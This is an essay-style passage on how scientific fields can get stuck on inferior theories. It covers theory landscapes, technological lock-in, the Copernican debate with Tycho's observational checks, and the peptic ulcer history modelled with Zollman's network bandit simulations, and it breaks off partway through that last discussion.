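# Local maxima in science: how a field can get stuck on a worse theory, and the case for pursuing unpopular ones

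## What it means for a field to be stuck on a worse theory

In the study of how science develops, a local maximum is a theory that is better than every theory one small change away from it, although a better one may exist further off. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a point on a surface that is higher than everything around it but may be lower than a distant peak. Philosophers of science, economists and some scientists use it to ask how strongly agreement in a field supports the theory agreed on. If nearly every specialist works within the same theory, it may be the best one there is, or only the best one that people could reach by small steps from where they happened to start.

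The worry that a field can get stuck is older than the terms now used to describe it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists spend most of their careers solving puzzles within a shared framework and only rarely replace it, in episodes he called revolutions. Economists later built models of how a market can settle on a worse technology, and more recent writers have applied similar ideas to science. Whether anyone should work on theories that most experts reject depends partly on how often fields get stuck, which in turn depends on what "stuck" means.

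### A small landscape

Imagine that every possible theory in a field is a point on a map. Two theories are neighbours if they differ by a single commitment, and the height of a point is how good the theory is, taking accuracy, scope and ease of use together. This is a theory landscape. For a small invented one, suppose that the theories differ on three yes/no commitments. Write 1 for each commitment a theory includes and 0 for each it lacks, and give the eight possible theories these scores:

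| Theory | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The field starts at 000, which scores 6. Its members are competent and honest, and they can score any theory they try. They follow a rule that sounds like good practice, which is to change one thing at a time and keep the change only if the score goes up. They try 100, 010 and 001, which score 5, 4 and 5. All three are worse than what they have, so they stay at 000 for good, three steps away from a theory that scores 9.

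To reach 111 they would have to accept a lower score for a while. If they add the commitments from left to right, they pass through 100 and 110, and the scores run 6, 5, 5, 9. Those two intermediate theories are the valley between the local maximum and the better theory. The route through 001 and 011 is a little gentler (6, 5, 6, 9), but every route out of 000 begins with a loss. From 100, the only single change that improves the score leads back to 000.

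The field gets trapped because the commitments interact. Changing each one alone lowers the score, by 1, 2 and 1 points respectively. If those losses added up, 111 would score 2, and the field would be right to stay where it is. But 111 scores 9, because the three commitments work well together. Without interactions, changing one commitment at a time would always lead to the best theory. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) gives a reason to expect such interactions in real science. A field that adopts calculus as its main mathematical tool favours continuous models over discrete ones and smooth functions over fractal ones, so a change in one place makes sense only alongside changes elsewhere.

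The example leaves out a good deal. Real theories do not come with an agreed list of commitments, and whether two of them count as neighbours depends on who is counting. Heights also move. A new instrument can lower a theory's score within a few years, and a field may then leave its local maximum simply because the maximum has sunk. And scientists rarely know the score of a theory before someone has worked on it, often for a long time. (Researchers also run simulated searches on much larger landscapes, which bring in some of these complications.)

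### Path dependence and lock-in

A field that begins at 001 instead, with a score of 5, has two possible improvements, each worth one point. If its members drop the third commitment, they reach 000 and stop there with a score of 6. If they add the second, they reach 011, and the next step takes them to 111, which scores 9. Where the field ends up depends on which change somebody happens to try first. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options.

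The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its best-known form, for technologies that improve as more people use them. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that an economy can lock in to a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one. One of his examples is a table of payoffs for two technologies, A and B, and the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, discuss it at length. The first adopter gets 10 from A or 4 from B. A improves slowly, and pays 11 to the eleventh through twentieth people who adopt it. B improves fast enough to be the better technology once more than thirty people have adopted it. Even steps of 1 for A and 3 for B, per ten adoptions, fit those figures:

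| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Each newcomer takes whichever technology pays more at the time. The first takes A, and so does everyone after, because B pays only 4 while nobody has adopted it. No one has chosen carelessly. But after forty people have adopted A, the next one gets 14, and would have got 16 if all forty had adopted B instead.

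Strictly speaking this is lock-in without path dependence, as Arthur himself noted, because A wins whatever order people arrive in. An earlier paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, describes a case where the order matters, because there are two kinds of adopter with opposite tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind gets 3 points more from A, the other gets 3 points more from B, and each adoption adds 1 point to that technology's payoff for later adopters. At first everyone follows their own taste. Once A is four adoptions ahead, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and from then on everyone chooses it. The same happens with B if it gets four ahead. If each new adopter is equally likely to be of either kind, one technology reaches that lead after sixteen adopters on average, and each has an even chance of being the one that does.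 Someone who knew all the tastes and payoffs but not the order of arrival could not predict which it would be.

Theories plausibly improve with use in much the same way. People who work on a theory find better approximations, build instruments suited to it, write textbooks and train students. Comparing an established theory with a young rival is then like comparing A after thirty adoptions with B after none, 13 against 4. The comparison is accurate for the present but a poor guide to what B would be worth after the same amount of work.

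### Regret and avoidable error

A path-dependent choice is not necessarily a mistake, and much of the argument about lock-in has come from confusing the two. Liebowitz and Margolis separate three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret the choice and find it hard to undo, but they chose well given what they knew. Only the third degree is a failure. In this case, a better option existed, people knew or could have found out that it was better, and some feasible arrangement would have brought it about, but it still did not happen.

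Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable errors of this kind are rare in markets. Someone who knows B will be better can make money, for instance by buying the rights to B and paying the first users to adopt it. They also dispute a favourite example, the victory of the VHS videotape format over Sony's supposedly superior Betamax. Betamax had about a two-year head start, so it should have won if early leads were decisive. It lost because VHS cassettes held longer recordings, which buyers wanted, and the picture quality of the two formats was about the same.

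This reassurance may carry over only partly to science, because nobody owns a theory. A scientist who correctly believes that a neglected theory is better can hope for fame, but cannot use later profits to compensate colleagues for the lean early years. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves limit the claim to private markets in a later encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence* (1998), and say that less is known about other settings.

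Another of their points is harder to answer. Some people argue that electric cars would now be better than petrol cars if manufacturers had spent the twentieth century improving them. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that nobody can prove or disprove this, because it depends on what engineers would have learned from work they never did. The same is true of the claim that an abandoned theory would have flourished with fifty years of funding, so historical cases are most useful where scientists did eventually do the work on the abandoned theory.

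### How a field stays where it is

"Stuck" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

A field can be stuck because every theory close to its current one is worse, even though a better theory lies further away. In this case, scientists have tested the nearby theories fairly, so testing small changes more carefully will not help. They need someone to work out several changes together.

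A field can also be stuck because its members have stopped testing the rival theory. Suppose doctors know that a standard treatment cures half of their patients, but don't yet know that a new one cures 60 percent. There is about a one-in-six chance that the new treatment cures four or fewer of its first ten patients. If the doctors then stop using it, they collect no more cases, and their estimate stays at 40 percent or less indefinitely. One more decent trial might be enough to correct the estimate, since the doctors don't have to go through worse treatments to reach the better one.

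A field can also get stuck because its community rewards work on the established theory. Mabrok describes how this happens: doctoral students spend years mastering the existing methods, grant agencies ask for preliminary results that established work can supply more easily, and reviewers trained in the old approach judge papers that propose a new one. A theory is entrenched when it is held in place like this beyond what its evidence justifies. Entrenchment can outlast the other two obstacles, since a clear demonstration that the rival is better has little effect if the people who judge it have built their careers on the established theory. It is also the easiest of the three to allege, because supporters of almost any rejected theory can say that the establishment is protecting itself, and reviewers will treat a bad theory and a good unpopular one in rather similar ways.

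### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The field at 000 had a rule for which theories to keep, and its mistake was to use the same rule to decide which theories to work on. Accepting a theory means treating it as true or as the best available, while pursuing it only means judging it worth working on. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) traces a version of this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who proposed separate standards for the two in 1977. On Laudan's view, whether to accept a research tradition (a family of theories with common assumptions) depends on how well it solves problems now, and whether to pursue it depends on how fast its problem-solving is improving. A tradition can therefore be acceptable without being worth pursuing, or the reverse.

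Lichtenstein argues that many disputes that seem to be about which theory is better now are more directly about which will be better later, or which addresses the more important questions. Both sides of such a dispute can be reasonable. Kuhn saw an advantage in such disagreement, which Lichtenstein describes as a form of communal bet-hedging. If scientists disagree about what to work on, the field as a whole keeps pursuing several possibilities.

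So nobody has to believe a worse theory to cross a valley on the landscape. Most of the field can go on accepting, teaching and using 000 while a few members work on 100 and 110, which takes up only those few people's time.

It is hard to know where to send the explorers. Every theory one step from 000 is worse, and nothing shows which of them leads to the theory that scores 9. Three commitments give only eight theories to check, but twenty give more than a million. Laudan's standard helps on the route 6, 5, 6, 9, where the score starts to rise before the last step. On the route 6, 5, 5, 9, it gives no reason to continue until the last step is done. People who defend pursuing a rejected theory need some other reason to think it promising, and geologists' long argument over continental drift was partly about whether such a reason existed.

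### Science as gradient descent

The most ambitious recent statement of the landscape idea is Mabrok's paper, which appeared in April 2026. Mabrok compares science to gradient descent, the procedure that engineers use to train neural networks. It adjusts a system little by little in whichever direction reduces its errors fastest. As a formula:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta \, \nabla C(f_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the scientific framework in use at time $t$, $C$ is its "explanatory cost", and $\eta$ is how quickly scientists absorb small changes. The slope $\nabla C$ points in the direction in which cost rises most steeply, so the minus sign means that scientists move downhill. Because Mabrok measures cost where the landscape above measures quality, fields get caught in local minima instead of local maxima. The paper's central thesis is that the slope at our present position is close to zero, so no small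 change helps much, and that a quite different framework with a lower cost exists.

The cost combines three things: the phenomena a framework fails to explain or predict, how hard it is to calculate with, and how much it obscures the underlying structure of nature. Mabrok doesn't measure any of them or give weights for combining them, so nobody can calculate the slope for an actual field or test either half of the thesis numerically. The choice of weights could determine whether a framework that predicts more but is harder to calculate with comes out ahead or behind. The formula is best read as an analogy, and even then it assumes that frameworks vary continuously, whereas the commitments in the small example are yes/no.

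One objection Mabrok answers is that science does escape local maxima, as it did with Copernicus, Darwin, relativity and quantum mechanics. Mabrok replies that such revolutions are too rare and too limited for the size of the landscape of possible theories. Quantum mechanics gave up determinism but kept differential equations, and relativity gave up absolute space and time but kept the calculus of smooth surfaces. However, we can't tell how many revolutions would be enough without an estimate of what lies elsewhere in the landscape, and physicists would also have kept differential equations if they were simply very good tools.

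Another objection is that data constrain theories so tightly that little room for error remains. Mabrok replies that data constrain a framework's predictions but not its form. Newton's mechanics and Lagrange's reformulation of it make identical predictions, but only Lagrange's version extends naturally to field theory and general relativity. This is a good argument that form matters but weak evidence that fields get trapped, because physicists found Lagrange's version and use it. The remaining objections concern the limits of human understanding, which Mabrok thinks training and computers can widen, and theorems showing that no search method is best on every conceivable landscape. Mabrok argues that the theorems don't rule out some methods being better in practice, because nature is regular. That is fair, though the same regularity might be why small steps work as well as they do.

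The paper is more convincing about a particular case. The standard theory of how wings produce lift, due to Martin Kutta, applies to wings with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and Cody Gonzalez published a theory that, according to Mabrok, also covers other shapes. They built it from a principle of mechanics that Heinrich Hertz had stated in the nineteenth century. The early theorists of flight could have used that principle but did not. For a century nobody proposed the alternative, so the field stayed with Kutta's theory without reviewers having to suppress a rival.

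Mabrok's thesis would hold whether a field made an honest, unavoidable mistake or ignored good evidence. It would also hold where a field sensibly keeps its theory because the burden of changing theories outweighs the improvement, which is how Mabrok explains the survival of declining research programmes.

### What to ask of a historical case

Four questions are more useful than the formula for classifying real cases. Had someone put forward a better theory in a form others could work on? Was it blocked, or did it lose a fair comparison on the evidence available at the time? If it was blocked, was the obstacle a valley, a lack of testing, or a community that rewarded its own members? Could people have known at the time that it was better, or at least that it deserved more work than it got?

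The last question is the hardest to answer fairly, because historians know which theory won. That knowledge makes the early evidence for it look stronger than it did to scientists at the time, who had to weigh it alongside the evidence for many other ideas that later failed.

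## Heliocentric astronomy, 1543 to 1687

In *De revolutionibus* (1543), Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth spins daily and circles the Sun once a year. Most astronomers went on believing that the Earth stands still, as Ptolemy had taught in the second century. Since Copernicus was nearer the truth, the delay looks like a case of a field stuck on a worse theory. The economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) read it roughly that way in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*. They are right that astronomers lacked tests that could tell the two theories apart, which they say is why Copernicus won few converts for almost a century. But Galileo's telescope did much less to supply those tests after 1609 than they suggest when they credit it with the rapid spread of belief in a moving Earth.

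### Two sets of tables

In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers used theories like this to compute tables for predicting where a planet would be on a given night. The Alfonsine Tables of the thirteenth century were based on Ptolemy's theory, and the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold published in 1551, were based on Copernicus's.

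Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared sixteenth-century geocentric and heliocentric predictions with modern calculations of where the planets were. The two had errors of about the same size. For Mars, the errors could reach 5 degrees, ten times the apparent width of the full Moon.

The Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe, who ran the best observatory of the age, made the same comparison at the time. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects 301 checks of longitude (position along the zodiac) from his notebooks of 1564 to 1601, a few of which were ties.

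| Body | Checks | Copernicus closer | Ptolemy closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 51 | 7 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 35 | 7 |
| Saturn | 46 | 30 | 16 |
| Mercury | 32 | 20 | 11 |
| Moon | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Venus | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Sun | 73 | 15 | 54 |

Inference concludes that astronomers had a good observational reason to prefer Copernicus, against the common view among historians that his tables were no better. The totals favour him by 172 to 122, but the 301 checks are not independent, because Tycho often checked the same planet on neighbouring nights. Sixteen of the Mars checks come from 1591, and Copernicus did better in all of them. Ptolemy did better in latitude (distance north or south of the zodiac's midline) for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, in 84 of 132 checks.

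The size of the errors also varied widely. On 29 May 1591 the Ptolemaic prediction for Mars was off by more than 4 degrees and the Copernican one by a tenth of a degree. But in August 1593 the Copernican tables put Mars about 4.1 degrees behind its true place and the Ptolemaic ones about 5.3 degrees ahead, according to Tycho's entry, reproduced in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011).

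Better tables were weak evidence that the Earth moves, because anyone can redraw a Sun-centred layout with the Earth at rest and leave the direction of every planet in the sky unchanged. The tables differed mainly because Copernicus and Ptolemy used different numbers for their circles, and some of Copernicus's were poor. Blair's *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* (1990) describes how Tycho, puzzled by errors in Copernicus's figures for the Sun, sent an assistant with precision instruments to Copernicus's home town. The assistant found that Copernicus had its latitude wrong by about three arcminutes (a twentieth of a degree).

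### What Copernicus kept

The theory was attractive because it gave a simple explanation of why planets sometimes appear to stop and travel backwards for a while. They appear to do this when the Earth overtakes them or they overtake it. The theory also fixed the relative sizes of the orbits, whereas Ptolemy's astronomers could scale each planet's circles separately. Gingerich argues that this unity moved Copernicus, and that astronomy was in no crisis at the time. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables and found the plain ancient scheme underneath, with one epicycle for each outer planet. This contradicts the popular story that Ptolemy's followers had piled epicycles on epicycles until the system was close to collapse. Copernicus used more circles for longitudes than Ptolemy did, 18 compared with 15.

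Copernicus needed so many circles because he had the Earth move around the Sun but still held that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. Ptolemy had got round this rule by letting a planet's epicycle move unevenly, so long as its motion looked uniform from an off-centre point called the equant. Copernicus disliked the equant and removed it. But planets do speed up and slow down, so he had to add small epicycles, which gave almost the same motion as the equant.

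Copernicus also inherited a more damaging feature from Ptolemy. In Copernicus's system the Earth was the only planet that moved at constant speed, because its orbit replaced Ptolemy's epicycles, which turned uniformly. Johannes Kepler, who joined Tycho as an assistant shortly before Tycho died in 1601, thought this made no physical sense. He reasoned that if the Sun drives the planets, the Earth should also move faster when it is nearer the Sun.

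Kepler tested the idea on Tycho's records. Mars returns to the same point of its orbit every 687 days, 43 days short of two Earth years, so two sightings 687 days apart show Mars in one place from two positions of the Earth. With enough such pairs, Kepler could plot the Earth's orbit. The Sun lay only half as far from the orbit's centre as Copernicus had supposed. According to Gingerich, correcting this cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree, though some historians attribute most of this improvement to a better value for the orientation of the orbit, which Tycho already had. Kepler then replaced circles with ellipses, which brought the largest errors down to about 2 arcminutes. His Rudolphine Tables appeared in 1627. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) puts the overall gain in accuracy at nearly a hundredfold.

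Moving the Earth therefore improved accuracy only after someone had also changed the shape and speed of the orbits. A moving Earth was also hard to reconcile with Aristotle's physics, in which the heavy Earth naturally rests at the centre and the heavens are made of a different substance that naturally circles. Nothing in that physics explained why people, birds and loose stones would not fly off a spinning Earth or get left behind. Tycho argued that if the Earth moved, a cannonball fired in the direction of its motion should travel further than one fired the other way, and a lead ball dropped from a tower should land away from the tower's foot.

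Answering the tower argument required the idea of inertia, that a body keeps its motion unless something changes it. Galileo came close to it in 1638, and Isaac Newton made it a law in 1687. The tower argument was still partly right. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that falling bodies do drift because the Earth turns. But the drift is at most about two centimetres in a fall of 100 metres, and nobody worked out the mathematics properly until the nineteenth century.

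### The missing parallax and the giant stars

If the Earth circles the Sun, it is on opposite sides of its orbit in January and July. The stars should then shift slightly between those months, an effect called annual parallax. Tycho could measure a star's position to within about an arcminute, and he found no shift. Copernicus had already given the only possible reply, that the stars are too far away for the shift to show.

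The Earth's orbit is 2 astronomical units (AU) wide, one AU being the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It would look one arcminute across from about 6,900 AU away, so the stars had to be at least that distant. *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (Graney, 2011) reports that the empty gap between Saturn and the stars would then be over 700 times the distance from the Sun to Saturn, which was strange but not impossible.

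The worse problem was that stars seemed to have a measurable width. Tycho put a typical bright star at 2 arcminutes, a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Sun. Since the same distance governs how wide the star looks and how much it shifts,

$$\frac{\text{true width of the star}}{\text{width of the Earth's orbit}} = \frac{\text{apparent width of the star}}{\text{annual shift}}$$

If the shift is below 1 arcminute, a star that looks 2 arcminutes wide must be more than 4 AU across, which is twice the width of the Earth's orbit and over 400 times the width of the Sun. A fainter star, 1 arcminute across, would still be at least as wide as the orbit. With the Earth at rest, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, at about 12.5 AU, and the same bright star would be 80 percent as wide as the Sun. Better instruments could make the size problem worse for Copernicus, because ruling out smaller shifts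 meant that the stars had to be even larger.

Copernicans accepted that their theory required enormous stars. Christoph Rothmann, astronomer to the ruler of Hesse, asked Tycho what was so absurd about a star the size of the Earth's orbit, since it was still nothing beside an infinite God. Tycho replied that nature everywhere else shows proportion. The Dutch Copernican Philips Lansbergen was still making arguments like Rothmann's in 1629. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli conceded in 1651 that nobody could refute the appeal to God's power but thought that it "cannot satisfy the more prudent men".

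The stars' apparent widths were an illusion. A star is so distant that it is effectively a point, and the eye or the telescope spreads its light into a small disc. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks had watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a star cluster, and seen each star vanish instantly. By Tycho's figures, each should have taken a minute or so to fade. Horrocks's observations reached print only after Riccioli's book, and by the early eighteenth century Edmond Halley was calling the size of stars an "Optick Fallacy". Parallax took longer to detect. Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus's book. Even the nearest star shifts by only about one and a half arcseconds (there are 60 to an arcminute), roughly a fortieth of the smallest shift Tycho could have seen.

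### Tycho's compromise

In 1588 Tycho published an outline of a system in which the planets circle the Sun, while the Sun and Moon circle a motionless Earth. Given the same numbers, it predicts the same planetary positions as Copernicus's system, and it explains the planets' backward loops in the same way. Unlike Copernicus's system, it doesn't require stellar parallax, giant stars or a new physics of falling bodies. On the evidence of the 1590s, it was arguably the best theory available.

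In Tycho's system, the path of Mars crosses the path of the Sun, which is impossible if solid spheres carry the planets, as many astronomers supposed. Tycho could propose it only because his study of the comet of 1577 had led him to give up the spheres. So the intermediate position between Ptolemy and Copernicus was open to someone who had already dropped a belief that seemed to have little to do with whether the Earth moves.

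Tycho also tried to test the systems directly by measuring the distance to Mars. In Ptolemy's system Mars never comes nearer to us than the Sun, but in Copernicus's and Tycho's it comes to about half the Sun's distance. In 1584 Tycho wrote that his measurements showed Mars to be too far away for Copernicus to be right. By 1588 he was reporting the opposite, from what he said were the same observations. Blair connects the reversal to Tycho's own new system, which by then required Mars to come close. Gingerich traces the later result to measurements from 1587 and a faulty correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere, and adds that Tycho found the mistake himself and stopped mentioning the measurement. The test could not have worked, because astronomers then believed the Sun was at a twentieth of its real distance. Tycho was not a neutral judge, but he kept checking a result that suited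 him.

### What the telescope settled

In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between us and the Sun, so we should never see more than a crescent. The phases clearly refuted Ptolemy's layout, which never regained its standing. But Venus circles the Sun in Tycho's system too, and shows the same phases. Jupiter's moons, the other discovery that Akerlof and Michaillat cite, showed that not everything circles the Earth, which Tycho had already said.

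The telescope had ruled out one of the three theories, and for the next few decades its evidence on the other two tended to favour Tycho's. Small telescopes show stars as little round discs, which *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) attributes to light spreading at the edge of the aperture. Observers of the time, including Galileo, thought the discs were the bodies of the stars. The discs were smaller than Tycho's estimates of star sizes, but the telescope also tightened the limit on parallax, so the stars still had to be enormous if the Earth moved. The German astronomer Simon Marius noted in 1614 that this supported Tycho. *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019) explains that as long as observers could measure discs but not detect parallax, every star in the Copernican system had to be larger than the Earth's orbit.

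In 1651, forty years after the phases of Venus were first observed, Riccioli reviewed the whole dispute and listed 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) reports that he thought all 49 arguments for motion and most of the 77 against it could be answered. According to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), he regarded two of the arguments against as decisive: the star sizes and the absence of any visible deflection in moving bodies. Both relied on observation, and the telescope strengthened the first.

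Akerlof and Michaillat also write that astronomers before Galileo could explain away a misfit by adding epicycles, but Gingerich's recomputed tables contradict this. The largest single improvement in prediction came from Kepler's work on Tycho's naked-eye observations. Kepler's work did not strictly exclude Tycho's layout, since someone could have kept the Earth still and put Kepler's ellipses around a moving Sun. The Sun would then have had to circle the Earth by exactly the rules that the planets follow around the Sun, which is an odd coincidence unless the Earth is a planet. Newton's laws ruled out this arrangement, because two bodies that attract each other both circle their common centre of mass, and for the Sun and the Earth that point lies deep inside the Sun.

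Their model explains how a worse theory can survive when senior scientists favour candidates who share their views, a mechanism that fits some professions well. It is hardly needed to explain astronomy before 1650, because the star sizes gave even an astronomer with no such loyalties good reason to side with Tycho. Astronomers also faced outside pressure. The Catholic Church suspended Copernicus's book in 1616 and condemned Galileo in 1633, and after that a Catholic astronomer could not easily defend a moving Earth in print, whatever he believed. Tycho also cited scripture, but he was a Lutheran who made his argument about the stars decades before the ban, and that argument does not depend on scripture.

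### Whether astronomers were right to wait

Ball (2015), in *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, disputes the general claim that bad theories hold back good ones. Ball criticises the cosmologist Joe Silk for writing that Ptolemy's universe held back Copernicus's, and the physicist Steven Weinberg for thinking that the fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme came close to a Sun-centred theory before giving in to orthodoxy. Ball replies that nobody knowingly keeps a wrong theory when a better one is available. People keep the old theory because they think it explains more, sometimes with good reason. A theory is good if it accounts for what people can observe without too many arbitrary assumptions, and for centuries Ptolemy's more or less did.

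Ball is right about most astronomers between 1543 and about 1650. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (2010) quotes an 1836 encyclopedia on a French historian who had dismissed Tycho's argument because no star is really that wide. The encyclopedia made the same point as Ball by raising the question of what the historian would have answered in Tycho's time. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is at worst second-degree path dependence, a choice that people could regret later but could not have known was wrong when they made it.

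Ball's argument is weaker as a general one, though. A field can get stuck without anyone clinging to a theory they know is false, if honest people change only one commitment at a time. Copernicus's book shows the difficulty, since his change alone added little accuracy and created several new problems. Astronomers got past this because they could work with the theory without accepting it. Reinhold, for example, built his tables on Copernicus's mathematics without believing that the Earth moves. Graney mentions perhaps fifteen identifiable Copernicans in Tycho's time. This small minority was enough because Kepler later joined it and Tycho, who rejected the theory, had collected the data Kepler needed.

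The claim that astronomy was stuck fits the period before Copernicus better. Greek astronomers had proposed a Sun-centred system long before Ptolemy, and Gingerich sees no astronomical reason why someone could not have defended one centuries before Copernicus. Astronomers also had not exhausted the small improvements they could make while keeping the Earth at rest. Ptolemy's model places the Earth and the equant at equal distances on either side of a circle's centre. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, shows that setting the two distances in the ratio 5 to 3 would have made the model substantially more precise, perhaps enough to delay its rejection. Gingerich attributes the timing of Copernicus's work to a change in Europe's intellectual climate, which printing sped up. Copernicus could own printed copies of the Alfonsine Tables and of a digest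 of Ptolemy's book, and the printed edition of his own book later kept his ideas from being forgotten.

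## Peptic ulcers and the abandoned bacterial hypothesis

Tycho could not have found the parallax he looked for because no instrument of his time was good enough. Doctors who studied stomach ulcers in the 1950s, however, could have used an existing stain to see the bacterium behind the disease. Two researchers had recommended the stain in print in 1940, but hardly anyone was looking for bacteria. Ulcers are now a favourite example among philosophers of science of a field that dropped a good theory too early. They often explain the episode with a model in which scientists go wrong by sharing their results too widely. The model is worth working through, although it fits the history badly.

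### The received story

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Doctors in the late nineteenth century had two main explanations for ulcers. The acid hypothesis was that stomach acid damages the lining, and the bacterial hypothesis was that an infection does. Microscopists had identified bacteria from stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but nobody could tell which of them, if any, caused the damage.

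In the usual telling, researchers pursued both the bacterial and acid explanations of ulcers until 1954, when Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. Palmer found no bacteria in their stomach linings and concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination. Most of the field then gave up on bacteria and spent some thirty years trying to control acid with antacids and surgery. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but could not publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him.

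Palmer had used the wrong stain, hematoxylin and eosin. Šešelja and Straßer explain in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that it shows tissue structure very well but is a poor way to find spiral bacteria. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw the bacteria in 1979 using a silver stain, and in the early 1980s he and Barry Marshall linked them to ulcers. When colleagues remained unconvinced, Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and recovered after taking antibiotics. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, proved to be the major cause of ulcers, and Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

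The story appeals to philosophers because everyone in it who read Palmer's paper had a good reason to work on something else, yet the field as a whole went wrong for a generation. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, trace the account mainly to Warren and Marshall's writings, and note that nobody had supported its claim about Palmer's influence with adequate historical evidence.

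### Scientists as gamblers

Zollman borrowed the model from the economists Bala and Goyal and introduced it to the philosophy of science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Three years later, he applied it to ulcers. Statisticians call the underlying problem a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

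The doctors in the earlier example are in the gambler's position. They have a standard drug that they know cures half of their patients and a new one that, unknown to them, cures 60 percent. In each round, every doctor gives a batch of patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with to revise her estimate of the new drug by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief given new evidence. Learning stops once every doctor prefers the standard drug, because they already know its cure rate.

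Suppose a doctor starts out thinking every cure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for the new drug (a uniform prior). After $s$ cures in $n$ patients, Bayes' rule gives her an estimate of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Before she has treated anyone, this estimate is one half, the same as for the standard drug, so she is willing to try the new one. She gives it up once the estimate falls below one half, which happens when she has cured fewer than half of her patients. After three patients, that means one cure or none, which has probability $0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^2$, or about 0.35. After ten patients the probability is 0.17, the one-in-six chance from the earlier example. If she reconsiders after every patient, she gives up the new drug the first time failures outnumber cures, and the chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or two in three. In each case she has reasoned correctly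 from what she has seen, but because she has stopped using the drug, she can't find out on her own that she was unlucky.

Suppose she now has five colleagues who start with the same beliefs. Each of the six treats three patients with the new drug, and a tie counts as a reason to continue. They might all share their results, or they might sit in a ring where each hears only from her two neighbors.

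| After one round | All six share results | Ring of six |
|---|---|---|
| Patients each doctor knows about | 18 | 9 |
| Chance that a given doctor drops the new drug | 13% | 27% |
| Chance that all six drop it | 13% | 3% |

Each doctor in the ring has less evidence and is twice as likely to make a mistake, but the doctors make different mistakes. When all six see the results from the same 18 patients, either they all make the same mistake or none of them does. If they do, they all stop prescribing the new drug, and no more evidence about it comes in. In the ring, somebody is usually still prescribing the drug after the others have quit, and her results can persuade her neighbours to try it again.

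### Sparse networks and stubborn scientists

The problem in Zollman's simulations was much harder than this one. The success rates of the two options were 0.5 and 0.501, and each scientist ran 1,000 trials a round. The scientists started with different, randomly chosen beliefs about whether the uncertain option succeeded at a rate of 0.501 or 0.499, the only two possibilities they considered. Each success multiplied the odds in favour of 0.501 by about 1.004, and each failure divided them by the same amount. A thousand trials of the better option produce two more successes than failures on average, but chance typically shifts that difference by about thirty.

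Zollman compared three arrangements of three to ten scientists. In the cycle, each scientist talked to two neighbours, the wheel added one at the hub who talked to everybody, and in the complete network everybody talked to everybody. The cycle settled on the better option most often. The complete network did so least often but reached an answer fastest. In a check of every possible network of six scientists, more connections also brought faster agreement and more mistakes.

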